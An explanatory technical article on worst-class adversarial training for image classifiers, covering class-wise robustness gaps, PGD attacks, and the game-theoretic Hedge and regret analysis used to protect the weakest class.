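# Worst-class adversarial training and no-regret learning

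## Why does adversarial training protect some classes much less than others?

Adversarial training is the standard way to defend image classifiers against small malicious changes to an image. It minimises a network's average loss, and it leaves some categories far more exposed than others. Worst-class adversarial training is a variant that tries to protect the least protected category as much as possible. Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, and Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023), in *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, published versions of it. In both, training is a game between the network and an opponent that keeps shifting weight onto the badly protected categories. The opponent follows a no-regret algorithm, a rule for repeated choice whose average shortfall against the best fixed choice tends to zero over many rounds.

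### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An image classifier takes an image and returns a class, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. The limit is called the perturbation radius, written ε, and is usually 8/255. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so at this radius the attacker may change each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range. A person would struggle to see the difference, but when Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) attacked networks with ordinary training at this radius in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, the error rate was 100% in every class.

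The usual way to find an adversarial example is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes how the network's loss changes with each pixel value, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from its original, and repeats. Pethick and colleagues use 7 steps of 2/255 during training and 20 steps for testing, which is fairly typical. The 20-step attack is called PGD-20. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, is a stronger test that runs several different attacks.

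Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. An attack can miss adversarial examples, so measured robust accuracy is an upper estimate and tends to fall under a better attack.

Adversarial training (AT) builds the attack into the training. In the form that Madry and colleagues gave it, the objective is

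$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is an image with correct class $y$, drawn from the data distribution $D$; $f_\theta$ is the network with parameters $\theta$; $\delta$ is the perturbation; and $\ell$ is the loss, normally cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the network learns from the attacked images. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all images, and minimizing this average can leave some classes much less protected than others.

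A popular alternative, TRADES, splits the objective in two:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the loss on the clean image. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's predicted probabilities move when an attacker replaces $x$ with a nearby $x'$. This second term does not depend on the correct label and penalises only instability. β sets its weight relative to the first term. When Xu and colleagues raised β from 1 to 6, average robust accuracy rose from 42.3% to 50.7% and average clean accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.4%.

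Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each class has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, grouped into twenty superclasses of five related classes each (one superclass is "people").

### What the average hides

To see past the average one can define a risk for each class separately. The class risk of class $k$ is the expected loss on adversarial examples drawn from that class alone:

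$$R_k(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_k}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),k\big)\Big].$$

When all classes are equally common, the adversarial training objective is the mean of the $R_k$. Worst-class robust accuracy is the lowest robust accuracy of any class. Measuring that minimum precisely is a separate problem, and *GF-Score* (2026) attempts to certify robustness for each class.

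In a typical case from *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10. Under the PGD-20 attack, it correctly classified 71.9% of ships but only 21.2% of cats. Training to maximize average robust accuracy creates very little incentive to close this gap. Each class is a tenth of the data, so losing all robust accuracy on cats would lower the average by only 2.1 points, and a three-point gain on ships would roughly offset a three-point loss on cats.

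The incentive is even weaker with a hundred classes. When Pethick and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, average robust accuracy was 28%, and at least one class was at zero. The problem also occurs with TRADES. Li and Liu measured robust accuracy of 46% on average and 23% for the worst class with a TRADES-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

### How researchers established the disparity

Researchers have long known that models do badly on classes with few training images. Surprisingly, adversarial training protects some classes much less than others even when every class has the same number of images. Three groups documented this gap within about eight months of each other.

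Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, wrote down their protocol before running the main experiments, which is unusual in this field and makes the result more credible. They trained a range of networks on MNIST and SVHN (two sets of digit images), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, accuracy on clean images was about 9 points lower for the worst class than on average. After adversarial training, the gap was about 30 points on clean images and more than 30 on attacked ones. The study covers adversarial training less broadly than ordinary training, with adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet only.

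Xu and colleagues published class-by-class figures in the same month. The numbers below, restated as accuracies, are for CIFAR-10 with a PreAct-ResNet18, a close relative of the ResNet-18.

| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, AT | Robust accuracy, AT (PGD, 8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 96.0% | 88.3% | 55.1% |
| Automobile | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |
| Bird | 93.6% | 76.7% | 31.6% |
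| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| Deer | 93.9% | 79.2% | 25.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Frog | 94.9% | 87.4% | 48.5% |
| Horse | 94.8% | 90.2% | 53.0% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Truck | 95.7% | 90.5% | 57.7% |

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 23.5 points for cats, compared with 4.3 for automobiles, and raises robust accuracy by only 17.3 points for cats, compared with 65.7 for automobiles. The group found the same pattern with a larger network, with a different measure of perturbation size, and on SVHN, where robust accuracy ranged from 61.2% for the digit 1 down to 26.3% for the digit 8. The pattern also appeared with randomized smoothing, a defence that has a mathematical guarantee and does not train on adversarial examples.

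Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, then checked six datasets and found a gap between classes in all of them, from 6 points on MNIST to 78 on ImageNet. Their most useful finding is probably that automobile was the most robust class and cat the least in all twenty combinations of four defences and five attacks on CIFAR-10. They also noticed that stronger attacks reduce accuracy more for the weak classes. Switching from a one-step attack to PGD lowered robust accuracy by 9.6 points for automobile and 16.2 for cat. Pethick and colleagues later saw the same pattern when they replaced PGD-20 with AutoAttack. The average robust accuracy of a standard adversarially trained network fell from 51.4% to 46.4%, and its worst-class accuracy fell from 23.5% to 12.6%. Testing with a weak attack therefore understates the gap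 between classes as well as the overall vulnerability.

### Proposed causes

Adversarial training lowers average clean accuracy, so the wider gap between classes might simply reflect a worse classifier. Xu and colleagues raised this possibility and built a small mathematical model to address it.

The model has two equally common classes, labelled −1 and +1, in $d$ dimensions. Each is a Gaussian cloud. The centres are at $-(\eta,\dots,\eta)$ and $+(\eta,\dots,\eta)$, the standard deviation of class −1 is $\sigma$, and that of class +1 is $K\sigma$ with $K>1$. Class +1 is therefore the more spread out of the two, and the harder. By symmetry between the coordinates, the best linear classifier adds them all up, adds a constant $b$, and predicts +1 if the result is positive. Only $b$ remains to choose, and the value that minimises the average clean error is

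$$b_{\text{nat}}=g(\eta)=\frac{K^2+1}{K^2-1}\,d\eta-K\sqrt{\frac{4d^2\eta^2}{(K^2-1)^2}+d\sigma^2\,\frac{2\log K}{K^2-1}}.$$

Against a linear classifier of this kind, the best attack with radius $\epsilon<\eta$ subtracts $\epsilon$ from each coordinate of every +1 point and adds $\epsilon$ to each coordinate of every −1 point. This moves both centres towards zero by $\epsilon$ in each coordinate, so adversarial training on the original clouds is the same problem as ordinary training on closer clouds, and its solution is $b_{\text{rob}}=g(\eta-\epsilon)$. Since $g$ is increasing, $b_{\text{rob}}<b_{\text{nat}}$. The boundary moves towards the spread-out class, so clean error rises for class +1 and falls for class −1.

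In a one-dimensional example, two classes have centres at −2 and 2 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, with ε = 0.5. The best ordinary boundary is at −0.34 and misclassifies 4.8% of the compact class and 12.1% of the spread-out one. The best robust boundary is at −0.08 and misclassifies 2.8% and 14.9% on clean data. The gap between the classes grows from about 7 points to about 12 while average clean error barely changes (8.5% to 8.8%), so in this model, at least, a worse average does not explain the disparity.

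It is less clear how much this tells us about real networks. The theorems are about linear classifiers and clean error. In the model, the easy class benefits from adversarial training, whereas every class in the table above loses clean accuracy. Xu and colleagues address this mismatch by extending the model with many weak features, each with a mean smaller than ε, so that an attacker can reverse them. Ordinary training uses these features, but adversarial training has to drop them, which raises clean error for both classes, and by more for the hard one.

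Under this model, a larger perturbation radius ε should also increase the disparity between classes, because it moves the boundary further. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) credits Ma and colleagues (2022) with finding in experiments that training with a larger radius increases the variance in robust accuracy between classes. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) cites the same result. Figures from Pethick and colleagues are consistent with it. When they raised the radius from 8/255 to 12/255, average robust accuracy fell from 51.4% to 40.5% and worst-class robust accuracy fell from 23.5% to 9.3%. But they changed the radius in both training and testing, so part of that drop comes from the stronger test. Variance can also mislead when accuracy is low. A network that fails on everything has no variance between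 classes, so a lightly trained network under a strong attack can look fair only because its accuracy is low in every class.

The other main explanation is similarity between classes. Benz and colleagues found that the pattern of strong and weak classes hardly depends on the network or the training recipe. They compared each network's class-by-class deviations from its own average and got cosine similarities (where 1 means the same pattern) above 0.93 between architectures on CIFAR-10 and above 0.97 between optimisation settings. The pattern therefore seems to come from the data. They suggest that a class does badly when another class shares its features, as cats and dogs do. On CIFAR-100, the errors fall mostly within superclasses, so networks mislabel people as other kinds of people and almost never as reptiles. Zhi and colleagues likewise find that attacks on an adversarially trained network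 mostly make it confuse cats, dogs, birds, deer and frogs with one another.

Confusion matrices only show correlation, but Tian and colleagues also intervened. Their attack had pushed 200 cat images into the class "dog". They removed all the dogs from the training set and retrained. One might expect the attack to find some other wrong class for those 200 images, since there are plenty to choose from. Instead 119 of them became robust. (Nine classes are an easier problem than ten, so the presence of dogs may not deserve all the blame.)

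In another experiment they put coloured backgrounds behind the MNIST digits, with some digits sharing a colour. This barely changed clean accuracy after ordinary training, but after adversarial training the errors under attack followed the background colours. When they replaced the backgrounds of the CIFAR-10 cat test images with plain white, robust accuracy on cats rose from 26.2% to 40.3%, while clean accuracy rose only from 71.0% to 74.2%. So "similarity" here has to include incidental features like the background, as well as the resemblance between cats and dogs.

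Similarity and spread are compatible explanations. The two-Gaussian model cannot test similarity, because it has only two classes and each is exactly as similar to the other. The similarity experiments seem to be stronger evidence about real images, but the model better supports the claim that minimising average robust error can itself widen a gap between classes.

### Does the problem exist without adversarial training?

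Researchers still disagree about whether the gaps between classes come from adversarial training or from the dataset. Zhang and colleagues write that such gaps "are absent in models trained without adversarial training", and conclude that the adversarial perturbations used in training must be the cause. Their evidence is a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training whose accuracy is similar across classes. Pethick and colleagues also used a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, but they attacked it with perturbations of several sizes and found that its robust accuracy was uneven across classes. They conclude that the unevenness "seems to be an inherent feature of the dataset".

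How uneven the classes look depends largely on which accuracy is measured. After ordinary training on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy is fairly even across classes, and robust accuracy at 8/255 is zero for every class, so it can't show which classes are more vulnerable. Those differences only appear under attacks small enough that the model still classifies some images correctly. In a toy example from *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020), three classes have similar clean accuracy, but the points of one lie much closer to the decision boundary, so a small perturbation is enough to misclassify them. Deer in the table above may be a real case. Their clean accuracy after ordinary training is an unremarkable 93.9%, yet after adversarial training only cats are less robust.

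Even on clean accuracy, "absent" is too strong outside CIFAR-10. Tian and colleagues measured the difference between the best and worst class on each of their datasets:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy gap, ordinary training (points) | Robust accuracy gap, AT (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| SVHN | 5.5 | 37.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.8 | 52.8 |
| STL-10 | 36.1 | 51.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.0 | 44.0 |
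| ImageNet | 68.0 | 78.0 |

On ImageNet and STL-10 (another ten-class photograph set), most of the gap exists before any adversarial training. The columns are not a clean comparison, since both the training and the measure change between them. The radius was also smaller for ImageNet, at 0.007 compared with 0.031 for CIFAR-10, which may partly explain why the ImageNet gap grew so little.

Comparing clean accuracy before and after adversarial training is the fairest test of what the training adds, because the measure stays fixed. In the figures from Xu and colleagues, adversarial training roughly triples the gap between automobiles and cats, from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points. But it also roughly triples the error rates of both classes, from 1.8% to 6.1% for automobiles and from 11.3% to 34.8% for cats. One could describe this as adversarial training reducing accuracy on cats in particular,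 or as a harder task scaling up an existing difference.

Overall, Pethick and colleagues have the stronger argument about where the disparity comes from. The data largely determine which classes are weak, and adversarial training has a large effect on how much that weakness matters. Zhang and colleagues infer from similar clean accuracy across classes that the cause lies inside adversarial training. This doesn't follow, but they are right that the gap people worry about, tens of percentage points on a network meant to be robust, appears only after training for robustness.

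### An attacker who chooses the class

Attackers often have some choice over which images to attack, so average robust accuracy can be a poor summary of the danger. Someone who wants to cause a crash can decide which road sign to tamper with, and Pethick and colleagues point out that a sign recogniser with 99% average accuracy might still never recognise a stop sign. Benz and colleagues make the same point about the class "human" in a self-driving car. The weakest class need not be the one that matters most, though, and a defender who knows that pedestrians matter more than cats may prefer to protect pedestrians directly. Worst-class robust accuracy is the natural measure to improve when the defender does not know which class an attacker will want, or when every class has to work.

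An attacker can easily find a network's weakest class, because the weak classes are much the same across architectures, defences and attacks. An attacker who knows only what kind of images the network was trained on can train a similar network and measure which class is weakest. When Pethick and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with AutoAttack, the attack failed on 46% of images overall but on only 13% of images from the weakest class. A defender facing an attacker who can choose the class therefore needs to minimise the largest class risk, $\max_k R_k(\theta)$, instead of the mean.

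## How does protecting the weakest class become a game?

Minimising the largest class risk means solving

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{k\in\{1,\dots,K\}} R_k(\theta),$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. The simplest approach is to give the weakest class more weight in the training loss by hand. Li and Liu tried this with TRADES on CIFAR-10, where an equal share would be 0.1 per class. They raised the weight of the weakest class from 0.05 to 0.15 and split the remainder evenly among the other nine. Worst-class robust accuracy rose by 23.1% and average robust accuracy fell by only 0.09%. (Part of that gain just undoes the low starting weight.) When they went on to 0.25, both accuracies fell. So good weights can help a lot at little cost, but nobody knows them in advance, and a ten-class problem has nine of them to choose.

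Another simple approach is to find the worst class at every step and train only on that one. Plain gradient descent on the maximum risk does this, since only the largest risk affects the maximum. Training this way tends to be unstable, because a network trained only on cats for a while can lower its loss by classifying everything as a cat, which soon makes some other class the worst. The game-theoretic approach tries to avoid both problems by having an algorithm set the class weights and change them gradually as the losses come in.

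### From a worst class to a weighting of classes

Let $p=(p_1,\dots,p_K)$ be a weighting of the classes, meaning non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and let $\Delta_K$ be the set of all weightings. Then

$$\max_{k} R_k(\theta)=\max_{p\in\Delta_K}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k R_k(\theta).$$

A weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the right-hand side is never bigger than the left. Putting all the weight on the worst class makes the two sides equal. For example, if the class risks are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, equal weights give about 0.53, while the weighting (0, 0, 1) gives 0.8, the largest risk.

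Minimising the worst-weighted risk is therefore the same problem as minimising the worst-class risk. But the inner choice is now continuous, so the weights can change gradually. The objective is also linear in $p$, so the weighted risk under an average of several weightings is the average of their weighted risks. The convergence proof below depends on this linearity.

### The players and their moves

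The weighted risk is $V(\theta,p)=\sum_k p_kR_k(\theta)$. The learner chooses the network's parameters $\theta$ to make $V$ small, and the class adversary chooses the weighting $p$ to make $V$ large, so this is a two-player zero-sum game. Training repeats the game over many rounds. In round $t$, the class adversary sets $p_t$ using the losses from earlier rounds, the learner sets $\theta_t$, and the new class risks become available to both. WAT and CFOL are two ways of playing this game with a neural network.

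The class adversary is distinct from the attacker who perturbs the images. The attacker is already part of each class risk $R_k$, as the maximum over perturbations, and chooses a perturbation for each image independently. The class adversary sets $K$ class weights based on everything that has happened so far. Of the two, the theory of the game covers only the class adversary and treats the attack as part of the definition of the loss. In practice PGD computes that loss, so the class adversary can only respond to the weaknesses that PGD finds. If PGD misses many adversarial examples in a class, that class's risk will be underestimated and the class will get too little weight.

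The learner's loss can depend on who commits first. Suppose there are two classes and the learner must choose between two networks. Network A has class risks of 0.2 and 0.8, and network B has 0.8 and 0.2. If the learner commits first, the adversary puts all its weight on the chosen network's higher-risk class, and the learner loses 0.8. If the adversary commits first, its best choice is to weight the classes equally, and the learner loses 0.5 with either network.

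The gap disappears if the learner may randomise. Tossing a coin between A and B gives an expected risk of 0.5 on each class, whatever the adversary does. Von Neumann's minimax theorem generalises this: once both players can mix their options, the order no longer matters, and the common outcome is the value of the game,

$$v=\max_{p\in\Delta_K}\ \min_{\theta}\ V(\theta,p).$$

The value is never more than the worst-class risk of the best single network, and it can be much less, as here.

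### Regret

Write $r_{t,k}=R_k(\theta_t)$ for the risk of class $k$ in round $t$. Over $T$ rounds, the class adversary's regret is

$$\max_k\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}r_{t,k}\ -\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_{t,k}\,r_{t,k}.$$

The first term is what the adversary would have gained by putting all its weight, in every round, on the single class that was best in hindsight. The second is what it actually gained. Regret compares the adversary only with fixed choices. An adversary that could switch to each round's worst class after seeing the losses might gain far more, but no algorithm is guaranteed to match that. For a no-regret algorithm, regret divided by $T$ tends to zero for any sequence of losses.

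A player who puts the whole bet on one class each round cannot guarantee that average regret goes to zero. Orabona (2019), in the textbook *Online Learning*, shows this with a two-option example, restated here in terms of gains. Each round, the player picks an option, and the opponent then gives that option a gain of 0 and the other a gain of 1. After $T$ rounds the player has gained nothing, while the two options have gained $T$ between them. The better option has therefore gained at least $T/2$, so the average regret is at least one half. The player can avoid this by spreading weight over the options, because the opponent can then no longer make the whole bet fail.

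### Hedge

Let $G_k$ be the accumulated loss of class $k$ so far. An adversary who maximised $\sum_k p_kG_k$ would put all its weight on one class, which is the failure just described. To keep the weights spread out, one can add a bonus for their entropy and maximise

$$\sum_{k}p_kG_k\ -\ \frac{1}{\eta}\sum_k p_k\ln p_k,$$

where $\eta>0$ is a step size. The entropy, $-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$, is largest for equal weights and zero when one class has everything. Setting the derivative with respect to each $p_k$ equal to a common constant (the multiplier for the condition that the weights add up to 1) gives $G_k-(\ln p_k+1)/\eta=\text{const}$, and hence

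$$p_k=\frac{\exp(\eta\,G_k)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\eta\,G_j)}.$$

This is Hedge, which is equivalent to starting with equal weights, multiplying each class's weight by $\exp(\eta\,r_{t,k})$ after every round, and rescaling the weights to add up to 1.

Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, introduced the algorithm with a story about a gambler who divides a fixed stake among friends according to how well each has been betting. Their player wants small losses, so a loss shrinks an option's weight. The class adversary wants large losses, so the sign flips. (The update that Pethick and colleagues print for CFOL keeps the minus sign, which would favour the easy classes. That is presumably a slip, since in their experiments the hardest classes end up with the most weight.)

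Here are two rounds with three classes and a step size of 1:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, round 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Losses, round 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Weights, round 2 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Losses, round 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Weights, round 3 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

After the first round, the exponentials of the losses are 1.35, 1.65 and 2.23, and dividing each by their sum of 5.22 gives the new weights. After the second round, the accumulated losses are 0.7, 1.0 and 1.4, and their exponentials are 2.01, 2.72 and 4.06.

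In the second round, the learner reduced its loss on class 3 from 0.8 to 0.6, but the weight of class 3 still went up. Hedge raises one class's weight relative to another's whenever the first class has the higher current loss, even if that loss is falling. Class 3 would start to lose weight only once its loss dropped below a weighted average of the losses on all the classes.

The adversary gains 0.533 in the first round and 0.517 in the second, or 1.05 in total. It would have gained 1.4 by staying on class 3 in both rounds, so its regret is 0.35.

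The step size controls how much the weights change each round. With $\eta=10$, the first round alone would have given class 3 about 95% of the weight, which is close to training on the worst class only. With $\eta$ near zero, the weights would hardly move, which is close to ordinary adversarial training.

### The regret bound

If every loss lies between 0 and 1, the regret of Hedge over $T$ rounds is at most

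$$\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8},\qquad\text{which equals}\quad \sqrt{\frac{T\ln K}{2}}\quad\text{when}\quad \eta=\sqrt{\frac{8\ln K}{T}}.$$

The proof follows a single quantity, the sum $W_t=\sum_k\exp(\eta\,G_{t,k})$, where $G_{t,k}$ is the accumulated loss of class $k$ after $t$ rounds. It starts at $K$. In round $t$ it grows by a factor of $\sum_k p_{t,k}\exp(\eta\,r_{t,k})$, because the Hedge weights are just the shares of each class in the old sum. By a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma), this factor is at most $\exp(\eta\,g_t+\eta^2/8)$, where $g_t=\sum_k p_{t,k}r_{t,k}$ is the adversary's gain in the round. So after $T$ rounds

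$$\exp\big(\eta\max_k G_{T,k}\big)\ \le\ W_T\ \le\ K\exp\Big(\eta\sum_t g_t+\frac{\eta^2T}{8}\Big).$$

The left-hand inequality holds because a sum of positive terms is at least as big as its largest term. Taking logarithms, dividing by $\eta$ and rearranging gives the bound.

*Periodicity in Hedge-myopic system and an asymmetric NE-solving paradigm* (2024) gives the bound in this form. The leading term in Freund and Schapire's original analysis is about twice as large, and they point out that no algorithm can improve on the square root by more than a constant factor.

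For ten classes, the average regret per round is at most 0.107 after 100 rounds and 0.034 after 1,000. Lowering this bound to 0.01 takes about 11,500 rounds, or twice that with a hundred classes. The number of classes matters little because the bound depends only on its logarithm. The bound shrinks slowly with the number of rounds, $T$, because halving it takes four times as many rounds.

The bound needs no assumption about how the losses are generated. Freund and Schapire allow them to depend even on the weights the player has just chosen. Worst-class training needs this because the learner trains on the current weights, so the resulting losses depend on them.

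### Why low regret protects the worst class

The class adversary's regret bound does not by itself protect any class. It ensures that the adversary finds the weaknesses that are there, but the learner also has to respond well. Suppose that after $T$ rounds the class adversary has average regret $\rho_A$ and the learner has average regret $\rho_L$, where

$$\rho_L=\frac1T\sum_{t}V(\theta_t,p_t)-\min_{\theta}\frac1T\sum_{t}V(\theta,p_t)$$

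measures how much more the learner lost than the best single network would have lost against the same sequence of weightings. Let $\bar p$ be the average of the weightings $p_1,\dots,p_T$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}\max_k\frac1T\sum_tR_k(\theta_t)&=\frac1T\sum_tV(\theta_t,p_t)+\rho_A\\&=\min_\theta V(\theta,\bar p)+\rho_L+\rho_A\\&\le v+\rho_L+\rho_A.\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the definition of the adversary's regret. The second uses the definition of the learner's regret and linearity, which lets us replace the whole sequence of weightings with $\bar p$. The last line holds because $v$ is the largest loss any weighting can force on the learner, and $\bar p$ is a weighting.

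On average over the networks played, the worst-class loss is therefore at most $\rho_A+\rho_L$ above the value of the game, $v$. It can't be below $v$, because every network loses at least $v$ against the adversary's best fixed weighting. *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) proves a version in which one player uses multiplicative weights and the other always responds perfectly, and obtains von Neumann's theorem as a by-product. Orabona gives the version in which both players have regret.

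By the same argument, $\bar p$ is close to the best weighting for the adversary. At an exact equilibrium, the adversary puts weight only on classes tied for the largest risk. The game therefore does not push towards equal accuracy for every class, and an easy class can keep a much lower risk than the rest and get no weight.

### A mixture of networks, and what convexity would add

The left-hand side in the proof is an average over $T$ networks. It describes a defender who stores all of them and draws one at random for each image. Each $R_k(\theta_t)$ accounts for an attack tailored to network $t$, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker learns which network the defender drew. But almost nobody wants to deploy a thousand networks, and the proof gives no guarantee for any single one of them.

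If each class risk were a convex function of the parameters, a single network would be enough. The risk at an average of several points would then be at most the average of the risks at those points, so the network with parameters $\bar\theta=\frac1T\sum_t\theta_t$ would satisfy $R_k(\bar\theta)\le\frac1T\sum_tR_k(\theta_t)$ for every class and have the same guarantee. This works for linear classifiers with the usual losses, but it fails for neural networks. For example, shuffling a network's hidden units gives a copy that computes the same function, but averaging the parameters of the two generally gives a network that computes a different function, and usually a worse one.

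Averaging the networks' predictions works better than averaging their parameters. Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, point out that common losses such as cross-entropy are convex in the predicted probabilities, even when they are far from convex in the parameters. The ensemble that averages the predictions of all $T$ networks therefore has a loss no higher than the networks' average loss. The same holds for adversarial losses, because the maximum of convex functions over perturbations is still convex. The ensemble is a single deterministic classifier, but it has to run all $T$ networks.

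The theory doesn't support using only the last network, even though it has had the most training. The same problem appears even in very simple games, such as Orabona's example with payoff $(x-5)(y-5)$, where both players use gradient descent to choose numbers between −10 and 10. The averages of their moves converge to the equilibrium at (5, 5), but the moves themselves keep circling and never converge.

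### Replacing the learner's regret with a solver

The convergence argument needs the learner to have low regret, and there is no general reason why a neural network trained by gradient descent should. Chen and colleagues replace this requirement with a different one. They assume that the learner has a solver which, for any fixed weighting $p$, returns parameters $\theta$ with

$$V(\theta,p)\ \le\ \alpha\,\min_{\theta'}V(\theta',p)$$

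for some $\alpha\ge1$. A solver with $\alpha=1.1$ comes within 10% of the best possible weighted loss. In each round the class adversary sets its weights by Hedge, the learner sees them, and the solver responds. After $T$ rounds,

$$\max_k\frac1T\sum_tR_k(\theta_t)\ \le\ \alpha\,\min_\theta\max_kR_k(\theta)+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln K}{T}}.$$

The proof starts from the fact that a weighted average is at most the maximum. So for any weighting of the classes, some network has a weighted loss no higher than the best achievable worst-class loss. The solver comes within a factor $\alpha$ of that in every round, which limits the adversary's average gain to $\alpha$ times the best worst-class loss. By the Hedge bound, putting all the weight on any one class in every round would have raised that average by at most a small extra term, which is 0.068 with ten classes and 1,000 rounds.

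This reduction is attractive because it turns a worst-case problem into a series of ordinary weighted training problems. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) makes the same kind of assumption, with an additive error in place of the factor $\alpha$, and describes it as standard. The result is again a mixture, and there is reason to think this is unavoidable in general. Chen and colleagues show that finding a single solution with a comparable guarantee is NP-hard, even with a perfect solver and a modest number of loss functions. They also note that in the convex case, when there are few losses, one could minimise the maximum directly. With only ten classes, then, the reason for using the game is either that neural networks are non-convex or that evaluating every class takes too much computation.

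Another way to deal with non-convexity is to give the learner low regret directly. In *Learning in Non-convex Games with an Optimization Oracle* (2018), each player uses a solver to best-respond to the past with some random noise added. The players reach an approximate equilibrium with error $\varepsilon$ after a number of rounds that grows as a polynomial in the dimension $d$ divided by $\varepsilon^3$. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so for image classifiers this result mostly shows what is possible in principle.

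Taken literally, the solver would be a full adversarial training run with the class weights held fixed, and 1,000 rounds would mean 1,000 such runs. Gradient training instead moves the parameters only a short way downhill on the current weighted loss each round, starting from where the previous round left them. The parameters are not guaranteed to end up near the best response to the current weights, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that for neural networks they assume a good solver without being able to prove that they have one.

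The informal case for gradient steps is that the class weights change slowly. With ten classes, 1,000 rounds and the step size from the regret bound ($\eta\approx0.14$), the ratio between two classes' weights can change by at most 15% in a round, so a network that was nearly optimal for the old weights is probably close to optimal for the new ones. This heuristic seems reasonable, but it gets weaker as the step size grows.

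### Boosting, hard examples and labelled groups

The game is much older than adversarial training. Freund and Schapire developed Hedge partly for boosting, which combines many mediocre classifiers into a good one. In the simplest case, there are two classes, $m$ training examples, and a "weak learner" that can find a rule with weighted error of at most $\frac12-\gamma$ for any weighting of the examples. In each round, Hedge raises the weights of the examples that the last rule got wrong, and the weak learner returns a new rule.

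The adversary gains at most $\frac12-\gamma$ per round. The regret bound therefore limits the share of rules that are wrong on any example to $\frac12-\gamma+\sqrt{\ln m/(2T)}$. Once $T$ exceeds $\ln m/(2\gamma^2)$, this limit is below one half, so a majority vote of the rules is right on every training example. For 50,000 examples and $\gamma=0.1$, that takes 541 rounds. AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, refines this method and does not require $\gamma$ in advance.

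Boosting is the same game with examples in place of classes. The biggest difference is probably the final output. A boosting algorithm outputs the vote of all its rules, so it actually uses the mixture that the theorem is about, which is practical because each rule can be tiny.

In *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016) brought the idea closer to deep learning. They minimise the largest loss over all training examples, using any online learning algorithm as the learner and a variant of Exp3 as the adversary. Exp3 is similar to Hedge, but the player sees only the payoff of the option it tried, so each round needs the loss of just one example. Their guarantee requires the learner's total loss to stay below a fixed number on any sequence of examples. This is a strong requirement, but the perceptron (a simple linear classifier) meets it when a line separates the two classes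 with a gap between them. They describe the result as an online version of AdaBoost, and it too produces an ensemble.

They also say that most people minimise the average instead partly because a single outlier can make the minimiser of the maximal loss meaningless. If one image of a frog is labelled "truck", the adversary will keep adding weight to it for ever. Having the adversary choose among classes instead of single images mostly removes this problem. With 5,000 training images per class and losses between 0 and 1, one bad label can change a class's average loss by at most 0.0002. A class full of bad labels would still get too much weight.

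Groups fall between single examples and whole classes. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) starts from distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the loss under the worst data distribution in a chosen set. If the set is too broad, the model is trained for distributions that would never occur. The paper therefore allows only mixtures of known groups, and the worst mixture is the worst group, by the argument about weighted averages above.

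One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of photographs of water birds and land birds pasted onto water and land backgrounds, which makes four groups. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land. A network with ordinary training classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average but only 60.0% in the worst group, apparently because it had learned to look at the background. Their method, group DRO, keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and takes gradient steps on the weighted loss. Their convergence guarantee covers only the convex case, and with neural networks the method needs strong regularisation to work well.

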